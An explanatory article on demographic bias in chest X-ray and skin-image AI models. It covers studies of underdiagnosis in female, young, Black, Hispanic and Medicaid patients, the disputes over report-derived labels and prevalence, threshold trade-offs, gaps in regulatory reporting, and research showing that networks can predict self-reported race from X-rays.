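# Demographic bias in medical imaging AI and the detection of race from X-rays

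## How image-reading models are trained and how their errors are compared between groups

Demographic bias in medical imaging AI is a difference in how well a model performs for patients of different sex, age, race, income or skin tone. Research has focused on three findings. Chest X-ray models more often label ill patients as healthy when they come from groups with historically worse access to care. Models can predict a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, which radiologists cannot do. Models that classify skin disease tend to perform worse on dark skin.

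It is usually a mistake to infer one of these findings from another. A model can have unequal error rates without using race. An image can carry information about race that has no effect on the diagnosis. The labels researchers use to count errors can also be wrong more often for some patients than for others. Distinguishing these cases requires some knowledge of how developers build the models and what the error rates measure.

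### From an image to a yes or a no

A diagnostic image model is usually a neural network, a long series of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes the brightness of each pixel as input and produces a score between 0 and 1 for each condition on a list. Developers train the network on labeled images. For each batch, the training program compares the scores with the labels, computes a penalty that grows with the mismatch, and adjusts every weight slightly to lower the penalty.

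Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained their models in a fairly standard way. They started with a 121-layer network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and shrank every X-ray to 256 by 256 pixels. For the largest of their three X-ray collections, they trained on 298,137 images and kept 36,421 for the final test, with no patient in both sets. They trained each model five times from different random seeds and averaged the results. The network received only the image, without the patient's age, sex, race or insurance.

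Somebody has to choose a decision threshold, the score at which a model's output becomes a yes or a no. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used a single threshold for all patients, the one that maximised the F1 score. For "no finding", the label they focused on, F1 balances the share of patients called healthy who really have that label against the share of patients with that label whom the model finds. The calculation pools all patients, so the largest groups have the most influence on the threshold.

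### Three collections, and labels from reports

Much of the research rests on three public collections of chest X-rays. The sizes below are those that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues worked with.

| Collection | Hospital | Years | Images | Patients | Patient traits available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 2011–2016 | 371,858 | 65,079 | Sex, age; race and insurance for many |
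| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 2002–2017 | 223,648 | 64,740 | Sex, age |
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Bethesda, Maryland | 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 | Sex, age |

Of the three datasets, ChestX-ray14 differs most from the others. It comes from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which admits patients because an institute is studying their illness and treats them for free. It has only frontal views, while the other two also have side views. It shares only seven disease labels with them, so its "no finding" label means the absence of a somewhat different list of diseases.

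The labels for these hundreds of thousands of images come from software that processes the reports radiologists wrote during care, rather than from radiologists labeling the images. The rule-based program released with CheXpert also produced the labels for MIMIC-CXR. It searches each report for phrases that name a condition, uses the surrounding words to classify each mention as affirmed, denied or hedged, and then combines the mentions into one label per condition: positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned.

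Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues then treated every label other than "positive" as negative, and gave an image the no-finding label if no disease was positive. A report that raises a possible pneumonia and affirms nothing else therefore counts as healthy. This simplification is defensible, but it means that "ill" and "healthy" in this literature refer to what a program extracted from a radiologist's report. Developers had checked the overall quality of the labelling programs, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues noted that, as of 2021, nobody had examined whether the programs worked equally well for different groups of patients.

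### The error rates

Because the model predicts "no finding", a positive prediction classifies the patient as healthy. A false positive is therefore a missed illness, whereas in most of medicine it is a false alarm.

Write Y = 1 when the label is no finding and Y = 0 when the label shows disease, and Ŷ for the model's prediction of the same thing. Within any group of patients:

- The underdiagnosis rate is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), the share of patients labelled ill whom the model calls healthy. It is the false-positive rate (FPR) of the no-finding label.
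- The overdiagnosis rate is P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1), the share of patients labelled healthy whom the model calls ill, or the false-negative rate (FNR).
- The false discovery rate (FDR) is P(Y = 0 | Ŷ = 1), the share of patients called healthy who are labelled ill.

The underdiagnosis rate is the share of ill patients whom the model labels healthy. The false discovery rate counts the same mistakes but divides them by the number of patients the model labels healthy, so a doctor can use it to judge how likely an all-clear is to be wrong.

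A fourth measure, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models of Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had AUCs between 0.805 and 0.859, averaged over all labels. A model can have a good AUC in every group and still make very unequal errors. If one group's no-finding scores are all somewhat higher than another's, the model can rank cases equally well within each group, but a shared threshold will produce more missed illness in the first group and more false alarms in the second. For the same reason, it helps to look at underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis together. A model that is worse at reading some patients' images will tend to make more of both errors for them, whereas a model that leans towards "healthy"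 for them will miss more illness but raise fewer false alarms.

### Why the rates cannot all be equal

In nearly every realistic case, it is arithmetically impossible for a model to have each of the three rates equal across groups, although this would be a natural requirement for fairness.

Take a group of N patients, a share p of whom have the no-finding label. The model correctly calls N × p × (1 − FNR) of them healthy. It also calls N × (1 − p) × FPR ill patients healthy. Dividing the second number by the first gives the odds that a healthy call is wrong, which is FDR / (1 − FDR). Rearranging:

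FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × (FDR / (1 − FDR)) × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same FDR and FNR but different values of p, the right-hand side differs, so the underdiagnosis rate must differ too.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 300 of 1,000 older patients and 600 of 1,000 younger patients have no finding, and the model's overdiagnosis rate and false discovery rate are both 20% in each group. The model correctly calls 240 older patients healthy. Because one in five of its healthy calls is wrong, it also calls 60 of the 700 ill older patients healthy, an underdiagnosis rate of 8.6%. Among younger patients, it correctly calls 480 healthy and wrongly calls 120 of the 400 ill patients healthy, an underdiagnosis rate of 30%. If the underdiagnosis rate is instead 20% in both groups and the overdiagnosis rate stays at 20%, the false discovery rates differ, and 37%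 of the older patients called healthy are ill, compared with 14% of the younger.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues give perfect prediction as the one exception, but the algebra requires slightly less. If the model recognises at least some healthy patients, the three rates can match across groups with different p only if FDR and FPR are both zero, meaning that the model never calls an ill patient healthy. Such a model could still raise false alarms, provided the rate was the same in every group. In practice, a model without perfect scores can meet this condition only by labelling a great many healthy people as ill.

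When disease prevalence differs between groups, a gap in some rate is almost guaranteed, so finding one does not by itself show that the model reads one group's images badly. Which gaps do harm depends on how the model is used. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue for equal underdiagnosis rates even when prevalence differs, because ill patients in the healthier group are just as ill. Setting a separate threshold for each group could equalize those rates, but it can also create a large gap in overdiagnosis, and the hospital would have to know each patient's group.

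They mainly have triage in mind, the sorting of patients or images by urgency. A patient whom the model wrongly calls healthy goes to the back of the line. A patient labeled with the wrong disease still sees a clinician, who can use other evidence to correct the mistake. The US rule for radiology triage software, as FindLaw reproduces it, limits the harm somewhat. The software alerts clinicians to urgent images, runs alongside ordinary care, and may not remove any case from the reading queue. Under that rule, a missed illness means a longer wait, which may be trivial for a slow-growing nodule but not for a collapsed lung.

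### Why groups differ in their labels

Two things can make p vary between groups. Prevalence shift is a real difference in how common a condition is. For instance, the youngest patients in these collections have far less disease than the rest. Annotation shift is a difference in how the same image appearance is labelled. If radiologists tended to report a faint shadow as disease in one group but not in another, the second group would look healthier in the data even if it was not.

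Researchers cannot use report-derived labels to distinguish the two, because both raise the share of no-finding labels. Annotation shift also distorts the error rates. When radiologists have missed an illness, a model counts as correct if it also misses the illness and as overdiagnosing if it detects it. The measured underdiagnosis rate may then be too low for the patients whom doctors already underdiagnose.

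### What the group categories measure

Like the diagnoses, the group labels depend on how records are kept. Race in MIMIC-CXR is a self-reported social category, useful for tracking how institutions treat people but a poor guide to genetic ancestry. A person's answer may vary with age, social position or how long they have lived in a country, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out, and a category such as "Asian" groups populations that have little in common medically. Race and insurance are recorded only for patients who entered intensive care, so about 100,000 X-rays have neither. Of the images with a recorded race, about 68% come from white patients, 19% from Black patients, 6% from Hispanic patients and 3% from Asian patients.

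Insurance type stands in for income, which the hospital did not record. Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, accounts for 9% of the images with insurance data. Medicaid status identifies poorer patients, but not those who are uninsured or have other insurance. Medicare accounts for 46% and is mainly for people over 65, so comparing it with other insurance types largely compares age groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues therefore left it out of their results by insurance type.

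Studies of skin images usually group people by Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-step scale from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The American dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised it in the 1970s to predict how readily skin burns or tans, as a guide to doses of ultraviolet treatment, and researchers later adopted it as a measure of colour. The original scale covered only white skin. The two darkest types were added later, so the scale is coarse for darker skin, where many studies of bias most need detail. Annotators often assign the type from a photograph, so lighting and camera settings affect the result. The scale also does not measure race, and people who report the same race can be several steps apart.

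### What product makers disclose

All of these comparisons require test results broken down by group, which are scarce for commercial products. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) collected 545 published studies that validated 252 radiology products for *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*. In 392 of the studies, the researchers described their patients by sex, age group or race. Only 77 of the 545 (14%) gave both the size of the groups and the product's performance in each. The racial make-up of the patients was reported in 45 studies, and 8 of those also reported performance by race. Walston and colleagues found no significant improvement in reporting over the years, and no sign that sponsorship by the manufacturer affected it.

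A product can have a high overall detection rate and still miss many cases in one group. If it detects 84% of all cases and women make up 47% of them, its detection rate among women could in principle be as low as 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of the cases, the rate could be zero. Nobody has found gaps that large in these products, but the overall rate alone does not rule them out. Even results broken down by group may be based on too few patients to be useful. Walston and colleagues estimated that 14 of 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis detectors had too few patients for a reliable comparison between men and women.

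Their review covers published studies, which one author searched for and selected. Regulatory documents appear no better at reporting demographics. Public summaries gave the demographics of study participants for only 4% of 151 imaging algorithms that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2008 and 2021, according to *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. In Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no approved product in its sample with results broken down by age, sex or ethnicity.

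US law does not plainly require separate results for each demographic group. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most came through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Some types of software must meet extra conditions. For programs that help to diagnose cancer, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* requires enough test cases from "important cohorts" to estimate performance in each. Its examples are subsets defined by confounders, effect modifiers, other diseases and the way the image was acquired. The rule does not name age, sex or race, though a reviewer could well count age or sex as confounders.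 The rule for triage software has nearly the same wording.

In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition to exempt some detection, diagnosis and triage software from 510(k) review, citing variable performance and the risk of false results among its reasons, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), addresses demographics more specifically and recommends collecting evidence on whether a device benefits patients similarly across race, ethnicity, sex and age. The guidance would not bind manufacturers even in its final form. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency listed its completion among its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

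## Whether chest X-ray models miss more illness in underserved patients

Makers of commercial products rarely publish results by group, so most of the evidence on missed illness comes from models that researchers trained themselves on public X-rays. The debate began with a 2021 study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, whose models more often labeled ill patients healthy if they were female, young, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid. Since then the debate has mainly been about the cause. The models may have learned to miss illness in these patients, perhaps from doctors who had missed it. The gaps may also arise because illness is less common in these groups.

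### Who the models missed

The study covered 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained their 121-layer network, a DenseNet-121, separately on each of the three public collections and on all three combined. These groups had the highest underdiagnosis rates:

| Training data | Sex | Age | Age among women |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Female | 0–20 | 0–20 |
| CheXpert | Female | 20–40 | 20–40 |
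| ChestX-ray14 (NIH) | Male | Over 80 | 0–20 |
| All three combined | Female | 0–20 | 0–20 |

In MIMIC-CXR, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid also had higher rates of missed illness than other patients. Rates were usually higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. The model missed illness in Hispanic women more often than in white women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were female, Black or on Medicaid. But the smallest combined groups did not always have the highest rates, and some of the gaps were small. In CheXpert, women had only a slightly higher rate than men, according to the supplement to an earlier version of the study, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues' *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*.

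The pattern reversed in the NIH data for both sex and age. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to small numbers, as the test set had only 37 no-finding images from patients over 80. However, that number limits the estimate of overdiagnosis, whereas the estimate of underdiagnosis depends on the number of ill patients. Small numbers can hardly explain the reversal by sex, because women account for 44% of the NIH images. The hospital's unusual way of admitting patients is a likelier reason. If so, the gaps depend a good deal on which patients a dataset includes.

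Underdiagnosis rates also depend on the kind of illness. Ill patients whom the models classified as healthy were more likely than other ill patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have fluid around the lungs. A group whose typical diseases are hard to see on an X-ray would therefore have a higher underdiagnosis rate even if the model detected each disease equally well in every group.

### More missed illness and fewer false alarms

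In MIMIC-CXR, the models missed more illness and raised fewer false alarms in the underserved groups, and the other collections mostly showed the same pattern. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues called this pattern "consistent only with selective algorithmic underdiagnosis" rather than with undirected error. Doctors already underdiagnose some of these groups. Black patients, for instance, are more likely than white patients to have undiagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Since the labels come from doctors' reports, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that the models had probably learned this bias and amplified it.

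The pattern is evidence against random error but doesn't establish selective bias. A model that treats every group the same way can also produce it, as a hypothetical example shows.

In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 patients, all correctly labelled. The model gives every patient a no-finding score of either 0.05 or 0.45. It is equally well calibrated for both groups. In each, 45% of the patients who score 0.45 have no finding, as do 5% of those who score 0.05. The threshold is 0.3 for everyone.

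| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scoring 0.45, whom the model calls healthy | 100 | 400 |
| Patients scoring 0.05, whom the model calls ill | 900 | 600 |
| Patients with no finding | 45 + 45 = 90 (9%) | 180 + 30 = 210 (21%) |
| Underdiagnosis rate | 55 of 910 (6%) | 220 of 790 (28%) |
| Overdiagnosis rate | 45 of 90 (50%) | 30 of 210 (14%) |
| False discovery rate | 55 of 100 (55%) | 220 of 400 (55%) |

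Group B's underdiagnosis rate is more than four times group A's, and its overdiagnosis rate is less than a third of group A's. This happens even though every label is correct, a given score means the same in both groups, and an all-clear is equally reliable in both. The F1 rule of the 2021 study would allow a threshold of 0.3 here.

The ill patients in group B get higher no-finding scores than the ill patients in group A. Their illness may be milder and harder to see, or the model may be detecting signs of youth in the image and raising the score because young people are generally healthier. The second explanation is more worrying, since the model would then be more likely to miss a young patient's illness because of other young people's good health.

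*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) reports that 9% of Black women over 40 in CheXpert have the no-finding label, compared with 21% of those under 40. The shares for the same age groups are 7% and 15% among white women, and 9% and 14% among Asian women. Age makes more difference than race in these figures, so a comparison of races that does not adjust for age may partly reflect differences in age.

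The false discovery rates in the 2021 study also suggest that differences in how common disease is explain a good part of the gaps for age and sex, as long as the labels are sound. Judged by those labels, a smaller share of the models' all-clears were wrong for women than for men, and for younger patients than for older ones. If the models had leaned towards "healthy" for young patients without good reason, one would expect a larger share of their all-clears to be wrong.

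### The objection about the labels

Bernhardt and colleagues questioned whether the design of the 2021 study could detect underdiagnosis. The groups differ in make-up (most patients are white, and the age distributions vary), in how common disease is, and possibly in how accurately doctors labelled them. Differences in make-up and prevalence do not change the relation between image and label, so a given shadow means the same in everyone. A model can learn that relation correctly and still have unequal error rates at a single threshold. Developers can then narrow the gaps by resampling the data, giving some patients more weight in training or adjusting the thresholds.

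Under annotation shift, the same shadow on an X-ray is labelled differently in different patient groups, so the network is trained on contradictory labels. Reweighting the data cannot correct this because it doesn't identify which labels are right. Bernhardt and colleagues consider relabelling the images the most effective remedy and possibly the only one.

They also pointed out that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues divided each collection at random, so any bias in the training labels is also in the test labels. Suppose a group contains 100 healthy and 100 ill patients, and doctors overlook the illness in 20 of them. The labels will show 120 healthy patients and 80 ill ones. A model that makes the same diagnoses as the doctors will appear to make no errors, although it misses a fifth of the ill patients. A model that classifies every patient correctly will appear to overdiagnose 20 of the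 120 patients labelled healthy, or 17%.

Interpreting a measured gap as real underdiagnosis assumes that the test labels are largely correct. But the training labels come from the same source, and if they are correct too, the model had no biased labels to learn from.

This is a serious problem for the claim that the models inherited their bias from doctors, but it does not explain the gaps away. A model that corrected doctors' oversights would have more overdiagnosis in underserved groups, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found less. A model that imperfectly copied biased labels could well produce the pattern they found. Overlooked illness raises a group's share of no-finding labels just as good health does, and a single threshold then has the same effect as in the example of groups A and B.

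In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) generalized the point, arguing that different causes of bias can leave identical traces in the data but need different remedies. They also raised the possibility, largely overlooked in the 2021 debate, that the same disease may look different in different groups. Whether a model should use a difference in recorded prevalence depends on its cause. Older people have more Alzheimer's disease, and a model that reads brain scans should take that into account. But if a skin clinic's records link race to disease only because some patients struggle to get an appointment, a model should not learn the link. Forcing a model to ignore age would do harm in the first case, while forcing it to ignore race might help in the second.

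Noisy labels add to the difficulty. Bernhardt and colleagues note that CheXpert's automatic no-finding label had an F1 score of only 0.76 when its developers checked it against radiologists. Errors on that scale could matter a great deal for small combined groups. Bernhardt and colleagues did not suggest that the models were fair.

*Nature Medicine* also published a second critique, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu's *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), and a reply to both critiques. According to Lee's *Diagnosis* (2022), a short article in the magazine *The Pathologist*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues accepted several points in their reply, including those about prevalence shift, training on biased data and the use of software to assign the no-finding label. They maintained that the datasets contain biases that must be addressed before hospitals use such models.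 That position is easier to defend than the claim of selective amplification. It also fits their concern with triage, where a delay does the same harm whatever caused the error.

Researchers have since checked labels from four labelling programs, including the one released with CheXpert, against the readings of three radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays*. The programs were 83% to 94% accurate on 692 MIMIC-CXR cases balanced by age, sex and race, and 3,665 cases from Indiana University. All four made the most errors for patients over 80, about 16% on average. The models in the 2021 study mostly missed illness in young patients, so these errors don't obviously explain that gap.

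Radiologists themselves may also be a source of error. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) compared how often they disagreed about patients in different groups. Disagreement was generally low and similar across groups, with a somewhat larger difference by age, and the paper concludes that label noise is probably not a major cause of performance gaps. This is less reassuring about shared errors than about random ones, because radiologists who all overlook the same sign in the same patients will agree with each other.

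### Separate thresholds and their costs

If a single threshold causes much of the gap, setting one for each group could narrow it, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues saw several problems with this approach. Small groups contain too few patients to set a threshold reliably, and the number of thresholds grows exponentially with the number of traits. People's answers about their own race can also change, which would change the threshold that applies to them.

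There is also a mathematical obstacle to equalizing error rates between groups. Each group has a curve that shows which combinations of underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis rates the model can reach. Two groups can have the same pair of rates only where their curves cross. To equalize both rates anywhere else, the developer has to make the model worse for one group by adding random errors. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues doubted that this would be ethical.

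Equalising underdiagnosis alone is simpler, but it can greatly increase overdiagnosis. In the example, to lower group B's underdiagnosis rate from 28% to 6%, the model could call only about 87 of the 400 patients with a score of 0.45 healthy. It would have to choose them at random because their scores are identical. Group B's overdiagnosis rate would rise from 14% to 81%. The model could also close the gap by missing more illness in group A.

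A shared threshold can also be chosen to help the group with the lowest detection rate. For rare findings, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, set one threshold per finding for all patients. They chose each threshold to detect as many cases as possible in that group, provided that at least 5% of the alerts were correct. A hospital could apply these thresholds without knowing a patient's group. They left the model's scores unchanged, so any improvement came from the thresholds alone.

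On 78,946 MIMIC-CXR images, the model's miss rate for rare findings fell from 87% to 74%. It fell from 95% to 88% for the worst-off racial group and from 90% to 82% for the worst-off insurance group. The model flagged three times as many rare findings, up from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 studies. On 1,500 images from VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection labelled by radiologists, the miss rate fell from 47% to 27%, while flagged findings rose from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 studies. The Vietnamese results are shaky because the whole test set had only 56 positive labels for rare findings, and half the images had no usable record of sex. The MIMIC-CXR results are firmer but rather discouraging, since the model still missed most rare findings in every group.

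### Models that learn from reports instead of labels

Developers train a foundation model on a very large amount of data before adapting it to particular tasks. Some foundation models need no disease labels, which should in theory avoid one source of bias. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested this mainly with CheXzero, which learned from MIMIC-CXR by matching X-rays to radiologists' reports on them. To look for pneumonia, the program scores whether an image better fits a sentence stating that the patient has pneumonia or one stating that the patient does not.

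Yang and colleagues used about 859,000 images from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH collection, VinDr-CXR and the Spanish collection PadChest. In MIMIC-CXR, underdiagnosis rates for the no-finding label were again highest for women, patients aged 18 to 40 and Black patients, and higher still for Black women. The difference between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 was around 20 percentage points. Overdiagnosis rates showed the opposite pattern, as before.

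Of the 48 findings examined in physician-labelled PadChest images, 31 had a difference of more than 5 percentage points between men and women in the share of cases the model missed. For 45 findings, the share differed by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and patients over 80. The age difference for tracheostomy tubes was 100 points, because the model missed every tube in one age group and none in the other. Across all ages, 163 images showed these tubes, so this figure may be based on a handful of young patients.

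The most original part of the study compares CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images, using other radiologists' readings as the correct answers. CheXzero was about as accurate as the three or better on the main findings tested, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94. But its gaps by sex, age and race were larger than theirs, and the largest were between white men and Black women.

The evidence for this is weaker than the reported P-values suggest. Some are below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, probably because they come from comparing 1,000 computer-generated resamples of the same images, and generating more resamples would make them even smaller. Black patients account for 5% of CheXpert images, so a typical set of 666 images would include about 36 of Black patients, and fewer with any given disease. The three radiologists may also not be typical.

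Because the model and the radiologists read the same images, differences in prevalence cannot make one group of patients harder for the model alone. But prevalence can still affect the comparison, because a model that detects that a patient is young and lowers its disease scores accordingly will miss more illness in young patients than a radiologist who relies only on visible signs of disease. The radiologists' smaller gaps between groups suggest that these extra misses are at least partly avoidable.

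Only some of the objections to the 2021 work apply to this study. CheXzero was not trained on software-extracted labels, and radiologists or other physicians labelled the images for the CheXpert, VinDr-CXR and PadChest tests. But Yang and colleagues chose thresholds for overall performance rather than for each group, and found significant differences in prevalence between groups. Their no-finding results by race in MIMIC-CXR rely on automatic labels. The reports that CheXzero learned from can also omit findings that doctors overlooked.

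Training without labels did not reliably narrow the gaps between patient groups. CheXzero, which was trained this way, had smaller gaps than a conventional network of almost equal accuracy on MIMIC-CXR test images, but generally larger gaps on the other four collections.

*Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Chavoshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three other foundation models on 1.3 million X-rays. A classifier built on the models' internal features separated normal from abnormal frontal images very well, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.97. For every model, the largest gaps were between age groups, reaching almost 30 points. The conference abstract does not give the source of the labels, so the age gaps are hard to interpret.

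### Expert labels and commercial products

Expert labels avoid the errors of the labelling software, but they are expensive, and small test sets leave wide uncertainty. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) describes a method that combines a small labelled sample with many unlabelled images. One test used 500 CheXpert images that radiologists had labelled for an enlarged heart and 64,740 unlabelled ones. The method cut the variance of the estimated gaps between men and women by more than half. The model, a publicly available DenseNet-121, raised false alarms about equally often in both sexes, but there were signs that it found a different share of the true cases in each. The test did not cover race.

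There is even less evidence on products in use. Walston and colleagues found 79 studies of commercial chest X-ray software, 24 of which gave results for any demographic group. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, the most studied product, had results by group in 16 of its 34 studies. Walston and colleagues concluded that there is little evidence either for or against bias in commercial products.

*Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (2024) evaluates the program qXR on X-rays from 522 patients at the English hospital group Frimley Health. Of the 472 patients with a recorded ethnicity, 437 were white, 17 Asian, 6 Chinese and 12 of mixed or other ethnicity, so the non-white groups were far too small to compare error rates. The evaluation also shows how differently a product can be set up from the research models. By the reference reading, 458 images were normal, but qXR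 called only 348 normal, so it flagged at least 110 normal images as abnormal. A program that flags images this readily may miss little illness in any group, but it raises many false alarms.

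## How models detect race from X-rays and whether their diagnoses depend on it

The networks in the 2021 underdiagnosis study received only X-rays, yet they missed more illness in Black patients than in white patients. One possible explanation is that the networks pick up a patient's race from the image and that this changes the diagnosis. The explanation combines four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

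- X-ray images carry information about race.
- Networks trained only to diagnose disease encode that information in their internal features.
- Their diagnoses depend on it.
- This dependence causes the gaps in error rates.

Researchers have shown that medical images carry information about race and that diagnostic networks encode it. It is much less clear whether the networks' diagnoses depend on race. The best evidence that demographic information contributes to missed illness is about age.

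### Predicting race from an X-ray

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had reported being Asian, Black or white. They used about 680,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR (Boston), CheXpert (Stanford) and Emory University (Atlanta). AUCs on X-rays ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, and the networks also worked on X-rays from hospitals they had not been trained on. A network trained on the Boston images reached 0.96 for Black patients at Stanford and 0.98 at Emory. Other types of image gave lower but still high AUCs, such as 0.81 for mammograms.

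The study excluded Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded them differently, so it provides no evidence about the higher rate of missed illness that the 2021 study found among Hispanic patients.

Gichoya and colleagues then tested whether known differences between the groups could account for the result. They tried to predict race from each of these without the image:

| Input | AUC for race |
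|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Disease labels | 0.52–0.61 |
| Breast density and age (mammogram patients) | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build combined | 0.64–0.65 |

None of these factors predicts race nearly as well as the image does. The networks also had an AUC of 0.94 among patients with no finding, and did well within each band of body-mass index. That last result rules out body-mass index as the explanation but not body shape, because an index based only on weight and height is a poor measure of where a person carries fat and muscle.

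However, when Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on MIMIC-CXR data with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUC for race fell to 0.75. Their discussion doesn't address the drop. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may be part of the reason. If it isn't, disease patterns contribute more than the label tests suggest.

The researchers also degraded the images to locate the information about race. Low-pass filters blur an image by removing fine detail, and high-pass filters remove broad shapes and leave texture. Networks could still predict race after heavy filtering of either type, even from high-pass images that the team's radiologists could not recognise as X-rays. The AUC stayed above 0.95 when the researchers shrank the images to 160 by 160 pixels, and was better than chance even at 4 by 4. In most cases, networks could predict race almost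 as well from one ninth of the image as from the whole. Clipping the brightest pixels to remove bone left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95, although some bone may have remained.

### What the networks might be detecting

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested how well models could identify race from brightness alone. They counted the pixels of each shade of grey in 298,827 frontal X-rays and discarded the pixels' positions. The counts cannot show the outline of a heart or a rib, though they can still reflect body size. The best AUC was 0.77 for distinguishing Black patients from all others and 0.74 for distinguishing Black patients from white patients.

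Part of the 0.77 may come from differences between hospitals. Burns and colleagues obtained it by pooling all their data, and no single dataset gave more than 0.73 on the same task. Black patients account for about 18% of the MIMIC-CXR images they used and 36% of one Emory set, so a brightness pattern that identifies the hospital also helps predict race.

Gichoya and colleagues presumed that the Boston and Stanford hospitals imaged patients in the same way regardless of race. Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) casts doubt on this. According to Sutariya and Petersen's *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), Lotter found that technical settings such as the view contribute substantially to race prediction. He then calibrated diagnostic models to offset these technical differences, without using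 patients' demographics, and the underdiagnosis gap shrank.

Lotter's result is good evidence that part of the gap has a technical source, but weaker evidence that recognising race causes the gap, because the settings could independently make race predictable and produce the gap. Suppose one group more often has bedside X-rays, which hospitals take of patients too ill to stand. A network could use the view to predict race and also learn that bedside images usually show disease. Its errors would then differ between groups even if it encoded nothing else about race.

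Acquisition parameters also can't fully explain how networks predict race. Burns and colleagues trained a network on complete images from a single model of X-ray machine, with a fixed tube voltage and a narrow range of exposures. Its AUC for race was still 0.99.

In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AI models to describe in words how two sets of X-rays differ. They trained a network to predict race from 15,000 images, selected those it classified as white or Asian with more than 95% confidence, and compared the two sets. The white set had more medical devices, such as implanted ports. For the Asian set, seven of the ten main differences were signs of normality, such as well-expanded lungs. Shen and colleagues concluded that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction.

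Their evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion, partly because the comparison did not include Black patients. Even if the two sets differ in devices, the network may not have used devices to tell them apart. The system describes radiological findings, so it is also unlikely to detect a difference that radiologists have no words for. On 57 pairs of image sets with known differences, its top answer was right only 47% of the time. Normality is unlikely to explain how models detect race, since Gichoya and colleagues could predict race among patients who all had the no-finding label.

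### What diagnostic networks encode

Networks can learn to predict race from X-rays, so the images contain that information, but a network trained to find disease might discard it. To check, researchers freeze a diagnostic network and train a small classifier to predict race from its internal features. *From Detection to Mitigation* reports an AUC of 0.77 for race with this method, compared with 0.93 for sex and 0.82 for age. Sutariya and Petersen obtained only 0.64 for race on MIMIC-CXR. They trained their network on frontal views alone, with one image per patient and random changes to the images, all of which should reduce the risk of bias.

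Image models may encode race even without learning to diagnose disease. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, compared the features of several foundation models on CheXpert. The AUC for predicting race was 0.78 for RAD-DINO, which specialises in radiology, and 0.76 for DINOv2, a general-purpose image model. According to Sutariya and Petersen, Glocker and colleagues' *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) found that diagnostic networks encoded race about as strongly as a network trained only on ImageNet's everyday photographs. If the diagnostic networks relied heavily on race, their training would probably have strengthened the encoding.

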